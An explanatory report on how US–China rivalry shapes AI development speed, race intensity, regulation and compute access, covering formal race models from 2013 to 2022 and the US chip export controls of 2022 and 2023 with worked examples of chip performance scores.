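# Great-power rivalry and AI: how it shapes development speed, racing, regulation and access to chips

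## The four outcomes and the rivalry behind them

Great-power rivalry is sustained competition for security and influence between leading states. In artificial intelligence, the main rivals are the United States and China, which are far ahead of every other country according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated data collection from the research institute Epoch AI. Private companies build most of the technology, but both governments regard it as a source of economic and military strength. Future systems may include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as competent humans, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of it. Some people believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an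 AI Race* that this belief could set off intense competition whether or not it is true.

Rivalry affects four outcomes. Development speed is how quickly the most capable AI systems improve, whatever the motive. Race intensity is how much safety, or anything else of value, a state or company gives up to be ahead of a rival. Regulation includes the rules governments impose at home and those they agree with one another. The distribution of compute is how the computing power that trains and runs AI is divided among countries and companies. These outcomes can change separately, and even in opposite directions. People often use "AI race" to refer to all four, which makes a ban on chip sales, a quick model release and a weak safety law look like signs of the same thing.

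### Measuring the outcomes

One usable measure of speed is the number of points the best model gains each year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits this index to results from more than fifty benchmarks, or standardised tests, so it can still distinguish between models that have maxed out any one test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts public data on AI. That averages about 14 points a year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

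Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had sped up, but the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, had not. Two straight lines best described the three that sped up, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. These three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so they may overstate progress in work that is harder to check.

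Another common measure is the time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that range by spring 2026, which is a good practical reason to prefer the index.

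Race intensity is much harder to observe because it is a sacrifice, and measuring it requires knowing what the developer would have done without a rival. A rough proxy is the share of a developer's research compute that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how labs allocate compute. Anthropic's own figure for safety was 6% in one week of July 2026. Globaia notes that Anthropic counted work that helps safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Even an exact figure would not reveal much alone, because 6% is a sign of racing only if the share would have been higher without a competitor, say 15%. A fall in the share as a competitor catches up would be better evidence, but detecting it would take many readings from several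 companies.

One could instead count published papers. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of labs' publications into safety, capabilities and other work. Comparisons between the labs are shaky because Google DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from company web pages. A worse problem is that a lab that stopped publishing its capabilities research, perhaps because it feared rivals, would appear more devoted to safety than before.

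Speed and race intensity can vary separately. Suppose a company with no competitors acquires tools that double what its researchers can do. It can then improve its models twice as fast and run twice as many safety tests, so its speed doubles while its race intensity stays at zero. Two developers short of chips could advance slowly but race intensely, each skipping safety tests for fear of falling behind the other.

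Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is racing. METR staff spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR roughly guesses that AI's own help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Using better tools doesn't sacrifice safety, so the doubling alone is not evidence of racing. But during those same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. A company that wanted a slower pace but refused to slow alone would look like this, though speed figures cannot establish the motive. Outsiders also have little evidence to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found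 most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Regulation is best measured by counting the binding duties in force on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. These could include duties to test a model before release or to report accidents. Counting statutes is less useful because a single statute can create a dozen duties or abolish existing ones. The international measure is the number of such duties that the United States and China have both accepted, with some way to check that each side complies. Chan and Huamani report that Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, which suggests that the US federal count is low.

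Compute is the easiest of the four to quantify. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total compute. Measured by ownership rather than location, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

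### How rivalry acts on them

Rivalry most obviously affects these outcomes through fear of what a rival's armed forces could do with AI. Rendall and colleagues review analysts who worry that an advanced system might locate a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through, and so cancel the country's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures would work even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Even if Fearon is right, a government that has this fear will fund military AI, which speeds up development, and will try to keep the best chips from its rival, which changes who has computing power.

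Governments exert much of this pressure through contracts, since companies build the frontier models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives the example of US military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and raises the possibility that the government and the companies could become more closely tied. Development would be fast even without military rivalry, because commerce also drives it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in compute, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the expansion of large cloud companies and to demand for training and running models.

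Concern for relative gains is a different motive. A government with this concern judges a deal by whether its rival gains more, and may turn down a deal that would benefit its own country. Suppose a sale of chips is worth 10 to the seller's country and 15 to the buyer's (the numbers are invented). A government that considers only its own gain would approve the sale, but one concerned with relative gains would refuse it because the buyer gains more. Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, expresses this way of thinking. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a related worry among scholars that AI could upset balances of power, and cites the Space Race as a case where prestige also drove the competition.

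The same reasoning counts against safety rules. A rule that slows a country slightly looks tolerable by itself, but much worse if it doesn't slow the rival too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how often American leaders argue this way. Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit in 2025 that hostile foreign powers were weaponising AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has insisted that the United States must lead. The US government's actions have been less consistent than these speeches. Rendall and colleagues observe that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, even allowing some sales to China of the H200, a strong Nvidia chip. These decisions suggest that the gap with China is not its only concern.

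In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis examined in a classic article, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even when neither state has hostile intent. Suppose one government builds a large data centre to defend its networks. Its rival cannot tell whether the machines will train a defensive system or an offensive one, so it prepares for the worse possibility and builds its own. The first government now has a new reason for alarm, and both have spent heavily without becoming safer. AI fits this pattern well because inspectors cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of what AI systems can do as imprecise and often wrong.

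Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a side that fears losing the race may neglect safety to save time. Formal models of an AI race have tried to describe this trade-off precisely since the 2010s. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder, which reduces the chance of international rules.

Whether China is racing towards superintelligence is disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, and cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that American-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that it is. Their case rests on how China talks and behaves in public, which is weak evidence about anything its government might want to hide. Their stronger argument is that a security dilemma depends on what each side believes, so if enough people in Washington act as though China is racing, leaders in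 Beijing may decide that they have to race too.

### How AI chips are made, and who can block them

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, using lithography machines that project the patterns with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines. The foundry cuts the wafer into separate logic chips, which do the arithmetic. A process called advanced packaging then joins each one to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic chip working. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) tracks wafers, memory and packaging as separate inputs. None can replace another, so a country with plenty of logic chips but no suitable memory cannot build a competitive AI chip.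 Few firms master any one of these steps. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, Stanford HAI reports, and Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute. The United States leads in design software and Europe in lithography, according to *The Global Microchip Conflict* from ORF, an Indian think tank. A government with authority over one of these firms can therefore hold up the production of AI chips.

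Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory. The United States has used control over inputs like this as leverage against China's AI sector since 2022, through export controls, which are laws that forbid selling listed goods abroad without a licence. Control of supply first affects how compute is distributed and then, because training needs chips, how fast the follower can develop AI.

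China has leverage too, because it is strong in older types of chip, which go into cars, appliances and weapons. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that a coming surge in Chinese output could drive other producers out of business and leave the world reliant on Chinese components. Taiwan is a weak point for everyone. In an exercise for RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, in which China tried to unify with Taiwan, American officials and industry representatives found no good short-term response to the loss of chips. But Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. RAND expects the countries that can best withstand such a shock to have the advantage in the wider competition.

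### Common causes, direct effects and feedback

Rivalry can affect several outcomes at once, which makes it easy to misread the effect of any single policy. A common cause is a factor that moves two outcomes together even if neither affects the other. High tension, for example, might lead a government to restrict chip sales and, separately, to regulate its own AI companies lightly. A direct effect occurs when one policy changes another outcome. If chip controls made legislators more or less willing to pass safety rules, that would be a spillover, the effect of a policy in one area on another. Feedback occurs when a policy's effects change the conditions that led to it. Chip controls, for example, might anger the rival and raise the tension that produced them.

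An invented example shows how far a common cause alone can mislead. It has 1,000 cases, each a country in some year, and tension with a rival is high in half of them. Under high tension, the government adopts strict chip controls with probability 0.8 and has a weak AI safety law with probability 0.7. Under low tension, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. At a given level of tension, the two policies are independent.

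| Tension | Chip controls | Cases | Of these, weak safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strict | 400 | 280 |
| High | Not strict | 100 | 70 |
| Low | Strict | 100 | 30 |
| Low | Not strict | 400 | 120 |

Of the 500 cases with strict controls, 310 (62%) have a weak safety law, compared with 190 (38%) of the 500 without them. This 24-point gap arises because governments that choose strict controls are mostly under high tension, which makes a weak law more likely. For those governments, the share with a weak law is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. The controls themselves have no effect on the law here. If a decree imposed strict controls in all 1,000 cases, tension would still be high in half of them, and the share with a weak law would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%. A decree abolishing controls everywhere would also give 50%. An adviser who saw only the original two percentages might wrongly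 tell a minister that strict controls undermine safety law.

Suppose next that controls also have a direct effect, raising the probability of a weak law by 0.1 at either level of tension. A weak law then appears in 72% of the cases where governments chose strict controls and still in 38% of the others, a gap of 34 points. If a decree imposed controls in every case, a weak law would now appear in 60% of cases, and if a decree abolished them everywhere, it would appear in 50%. The real effect is therefore 10 points, and the raw gap is more than three times as large.

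The direct effect of strict controls could also be to make weak laws less likely, perhaps because controls give a country a comfortable lead that leaves its legislators room to regulate. If strict controls lower the probability of a weak law by 0.1, weak laws still appear in 52% of cases with strict controls and 38% of cases without them. The minister's adviser would still blame the controls, but imposing them everywhere by decree would cut the share of weak laws from 45% to 40%, and abolishing them would raise it to 50%.

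In these versions, comparing cases at the same level of tension solves the problem, but it doesn't if the controls themselves raise tension. Suppose the controls have no direct effect on laws, as in the original example, but the decree raises the share of high-tension cases from 50% to 70%. The share of cases with weak laws then rises from 50% to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The controls caused that increase by raising tension, but an analyst who measured tension after the decree and compared cases at the same level would find no effect.

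Real claims about rivalry have the same problem. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes, in discussing the United States and China, that arms races inside an existing rivalry go with a markedly higher probability of war. Some of that link may come from the arms races, and some from the hostility that produced both the arms and the war. Similarly, AI improved faster after April 2024, while talk of a race with China was growing. Epoch ties the acceleration to reasoning models, a technical change that could have come without any rivalry. No one can settle such questions by filling in a table like the one above, because there is only one US–China rivalry to observe. The most informative episodes are those in which a policy changed for some reason other than tension, such as a drafting gap in a rule or a company's lobbying.

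## Models of an AI race before governments acted, 2013 to 2022

Few governments had any policy on advanced AI when three researchers at Oxford University built a mathematical model of a race to develop it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Other researchers later changed the assumptions and reached some different conclusions.

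### Racing to the Precipice

In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

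A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Skimping on safety can raise a team's score by at most 1, so how much it affects who wins depends on µ. When µ is large, ability mostly determines the winner, but when µ is close to 0, skimping does, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

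In an example with two teams, A has capability 1.2 and B has 0.9, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both face the same decision and choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the difference between its own success and its rival's. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e), or 0.75, so A wins with a 25% risk of disaster.

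If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose, so it risks little by skimping on safety. The equilibrium safety level is s = x/(1 + e). A chooses 0.6 and B chooses 0.45. A wins again, and the risk is 40%.

If both capabilities are public, the risk for a given e depends only on the gap between them. When e = 1, B gets nothing from losing, so it would accept almost any risk to win and could raise its score to nearly 0.9. To stay ahead, A must limit its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, and the risk rises to 70%. If B's capability were 0.3 instead, A's lead would be 0.9 and the risk would be 10%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

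Public knowledge thus calms a lopsided race and inflames a close one. To compare the three conditions fairly, one has to average over all the capabilities that chance could produce. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster for µ = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
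| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every column. Extra teams also raise it, with one exception. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a big field. If capability also matters a great deal, this effect can outweigh the added competition. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

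### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In the 2013 model, total ignorance is the safest condition, and at high enmity public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. This surprised people, including the researchers who found it. In most models of ordinary arms races, where states build more of a weapon they already have, better information about rivals lowers the risk, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the 2013 model with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 3, the risk of disaster is 15% when capabilities are private and 30% when they are public. Disaster under private information requires a weak winner, so every team has to be weak, while under public information it is enough for the top two teams to be close in capability.

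This depends heavily on the rule that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace it with a contest in which luck plays a part. If k is a state's score and m is a number that they call decisiveness, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and at m = 50 it wins more than 99% of the time. Low values suit early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high values suit the last stretch, when the remaining steps are clear.

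Lower decisiveness makes cutting corners less worthwhile, because a small lead no longer gives much advantage. Close rivals who can see each other become much more careful in response. A state that can't see its rival and suspects that it is behind responds less, so the danger falls less under secrecy. In the paper's main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private below m = 6 and riskier above it. Knowing a rival's strength therefore helps when luck still matters a lot or when the knowledge reveals a wide gap, but does harm when it reveals that the rivals are level near the end of the race.

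An extension of the model assumes that the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This is probably closer to AI, where a company that finishes second has still trained and run a powerful system. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each side's own care protects it less.

The paper's historical cases give these results only loose support. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials couldn't check this, feared that they were far behind, and built quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows a false belief about a rival driving a buildup, but the Americans responded by building more missiles, whereas the model is about skimping on safety. South Africa's secret nuclear programme is a weaker example. Emery-Xu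 and colleagues use it to show how secrecy can keep a close race calm, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear technology.

### Laggards that gamble

In these models, a state makes one choice about safety and then the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a race in which states can wait. Two states learn about a risky technology over many periods, and in each period both have the same fixed chance of reaching the next of three levels of knowledge. A state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. The strongest version offers the best chance of a decisive advantage but also the greatest danger of a disaster that harms both states. That danger disappears at the top level of knowledge.

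The laggard gambles if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is the level of enmity, and a disaster is worth −1. If the laggard waits, it is certain to lose. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance that the deployment has no effect and it still loses.

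With e = 0.6, gambling is worth −0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.4, more than the −0.6 from waiting, so the laggard gambles. With e = 0.15, gambling is worth −0.175 and waiting −0.15, so it waits. It also waits at e = 0.6 if its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of victory, because gambling is then worth −0.61.

A race can therefore become safer when the laggard catches up. The 2013 model, *Racing to the Precipice*, implies the opposite for two rivals that know each other's capabilities. The models differ because they treat catching up differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state catches up by understanding the technology better, which also lets it get the same performance with less danger. In the 2013 model, a smaller gap only makes the competitor more threatening. An AI developer that caught up by copying a rival's methods might gain the capability without the understanding, and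 the 2013 model would then be the better guide.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their strongest version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader does too. A safety advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start deploying versions they had previously held back. Economists call this risk compensation. It matters less between bitter enemies, who are more willing to deploy dangerous technology anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk. The example assumes that states know the odds of disaster, and nobody has comparable odds for advanced AI.

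### Sharing the research itself

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers what happens when developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expects this to speed up progress modestly and to make the race closer, since everyone would be working from the same methods. In terms of the 2013 model, which he co-wrote, openness narrows the gap between developers and so lowers the leader's safety level.

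In Bostrom's example, making an AI controllable takes six months after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a two-week lead would lose first place to a less careful rival. A developer with a small lead would also fall behind if it used a safety method that made its AI run a hundred times slower. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, which doesn't shrink the leader's advantage.

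A serious counterargument is that if only one group has the best AI, it may capture most of the benefits or power. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and Bostrom accepts that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. Race models can't be used to decide how much weight the argument deserves, because that depends on whether one fears an accident or a tyrant more.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a sharing deal that might calm a race. The leader shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. No outside authority has to enforce the deal as long as both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Under unconditional openness, by contrast, the laggard gets the research without promising anything.

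Bostrom also linked the race to computing power early on. When algorithms are available to all, developers differ mainly in their computers and data. Computing power follows wealth, and governments can control it more easily than a sudden insight. He drew no conclusions about export policy, but the reasoning implies that open research makes control over chips more useful.

### Talk of a race and the first national strategies

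The models assume a race is already under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, asked how such a race might start and warned that describing AI development as a race is itself risky. According to the computer scientist David Abel's notes on their talk (Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*), they distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can shut down debate and set off a real one. A real race encourages corner-cutting and makes conflict more likely. If somebody wins, power may end up in very few hands.

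The models help to explain how words could have this effect. A politician who describes a rival's victory as the end of freedom raises e. With two teams, µ = 1.5 and public capabilities, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the average risk from 30% to 52%, even though nobody's technology has changed. A claim that the rival is only months behind would instead change the perceived gap.

The best historical evidence that believing in a race is enough to cause one comes from the atomic bomb. American scientists feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) concludes that two generations of leading experts "sprinted when they did not need to". But those physicists had good reasons to worry about a secret programme in a country at war, so their mistake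 is weaker evidence about the effect of slogans. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that military competition in AI isn't an arms race, but he still warns that armed forces that think they are in one may rush their testing.

Governments were publishing national AI strategies at the same time. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Other early steps had little to do with rivalry. The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI, and a German ethics commission wrote guidelines for automated driving. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, noted that such efforts had not led to an international framework. American rhetoric had become more confrontational by 2021, when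 a national commission on AI told Congress that the United States had to win the competition.

The timing of these events can't establish that talk of an AI race caused one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy. China's plan also came before their paper, and a government might adopt both a plan and the language of a race because it already saw a rival.

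Rivalry was also affecting regulation and chips by this stage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that people used race rhetoric around 2021 to oppose calls for slower development and stronger protections. In January 2021 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published recommendations on export controls and a national research cloud to give American scientists more computing power (CNAS (2021)). The goal of staying ahead of China could justify both of these measures as well as resistance to regulation.

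### Regulation and chips as missing variables

None of the three race models can represent those connections. Armstrong and his co-authors assign each team's capability at random. Emery-Xu and colleagues do the same, and interpret capability as the result of a state's wealth and military spending, which it can't change much during a short race. Stafford and colleagues ask in their introduction how policies such as America's 2022 chip subsidies and export restrictions will affect global security, but their equations don't include chips, and knowledge grows at a fixed rate. No player in any of the three models can pass a law. Naudé and Dimitri did study taxes and government purchasing as ways to make a race safer, but their 2020 model covers competitors within a single country.

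One can add the missing policies to the 2013 model by hand. In the earlier example, A and B have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, which both can see. With enmity at 0.5, A's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the risk is 40%. If A's government cuts off B's chips and reduces B's capability to 0.6, A's lead doubles to 0.6, which is enough for complete safety if enmity stays the same. But if the embargo makes the two bitter enemies and enmity rises to 1, A's safety level is 0.6/1 = 0.6, and the risk is back at 40%. The embargo's effect on risk therefore depends on how far it raises enmity, which the model takes as given. Later work by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager addresses part of this problem by modelling the price of computing power.

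A safety law raises a similar difficulty. With the original capabilities and enmity at 1, if only A's country requires a safety level of at least 0.9, A's score can't exceed 0.3, so B wins with a safety level just under 0.6. The law cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to about 40%, but A loses the race and, at this level of enmity, gets nothing from B's success. A's legislators would have a selfish reason to vote against it. If the same law also bound B, B's score could not rise above 0, and A could take full precautions and still win. Models published in 2026 examine the choice between slowing alone and slowing together.

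Chip controls and regulation also interact. If an embargo had first reduced B's capability to 0.2, A could obey its own law and still win, so it would have no temptation to repeal the law. Chip controls would then have made regulation easier to pass. But legislators who saw that large lead might decide they no longer needed the law, or might want to keep the lead for other reasons. A model would need legislators who respond to the distribution of chips to show which effect is stronger, and these models included neither legislators nor chips.

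## US chip export controls and the cost of computing power, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. It also restricted sales of the machines that make such chips and the help Americans could give Chinese chip factories. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, tightened the rule in October 2023 and again in December 2024, partly to close gaps.

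### The largest possible lead

Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argued that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*). The earlier policy, which he called a "sliding scale" approach, had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies.

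A fixed performance limit can produce a lead of this kind because chips keep improving while the limit stays the same. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a country limited to today's best chip will face rivals with chips about 4 times as fast in three years and 11 times as fast in five. If a sliding scale instead kept that country three years behind, its rivals' chips would remain about 4 times as fast.

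Sullivan also praised the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research and limited recipients' investments in China. The export controls and subsidies were part of one strategy, which could have caused both the rise in American chip investment and the fall in Chinese access to chips.

### What the October 2022 rule covered

US officials gave mainly military reasons for the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They believed China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. They also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military research, made it hard to know who would end up using a chip. The controls therefore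 applied to civilian buyers too.

A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Many other goods needed one if the seller knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a machine that can do 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second in a space of about 1,180 cubic metres. The bureau would normally refuse these licences.

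The rule also covered chip factories. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip any plant in China that made one of these products:

- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or smaller, with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer;
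- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less;
- flash storage with 128 layers or more.

Officials would presume against licences for Chinese-owned plants and judge foreign-owned ones case by case.

American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed permission to help such plants, even if the equipment contained nothing American. An American engineer who serviced a Japanese machine there without permission could be breaking the law. A public commenter warned the bureau that some engineers might give up their citizenship and take Chinese money to continue the work. The bureau replied that it strongly discouraged this but had no authority over immigration.

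Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so banning exports from the United States alone would have achieved little. The US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore used its foreign direct product rules, which also apply to foreign factories. These rules cover goods made abroad if the goods are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is a direct product of it. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip above the limits and hires TSMC to make it in Taiwan, TSMC needs an American licence to send the chip to China because it relies on American technology, even though the chip never enters the United States. A broader version of the rule covered 28 listed Chinese organisations, including several supercomputing centres.

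### Working out a chip's score

A chip's performance score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, the 2022 limit, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

Nvidia rated its A100, then a standard chip for training AI, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its links to other chips carried 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the second limit. The newer H100 performed about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 15,800, and its links carried 900 gigabytes a second.

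A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could comply by changing only the links between chips. For China, it made the A800 and H800, which had links of 400 gigabytes a second and the same peak 16-bit performance as the original A100 and H100. The H800 could be sold legally even though its score was more than three times the performance limit.

Slow links lengthen training because the thousands of chips used to train a large model must keep exchanging results, but the delay need not be large. In a hypothetical example, each training step on H100s takes 10 milliseconds of arithmetic followed by 2 of communication. On H800s the communication would take 4.5 milliseconds, so the step would last 14.5 milliseconds instead of 12. Training would take about 21% longer, and engineers could recover some of that time by having chips compute and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek,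 a Chinese company, later trained its best-known models on H800s.

### The October 2023 revision

By 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old limits. The National Law Review noted that the new limits no longer included link speed, so a performance score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. The new limits covered both the A800 and the H800.

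The bureau also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer might have avoided the limit by using many small chips. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had divided the design into three equal chips, each would have scored only 1,664 but kept the same density. The new rule would still have covered them, because it required a licence for chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Dividing the A100 into four could in theory have avoided this requirement, since each chip would have scored 1,248, but a buyer would then have had to connect many more chips.

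A second tier covered weaker data-centre chips, including those with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could send them to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days, unless officials objected.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted just beneath these limits:

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
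|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

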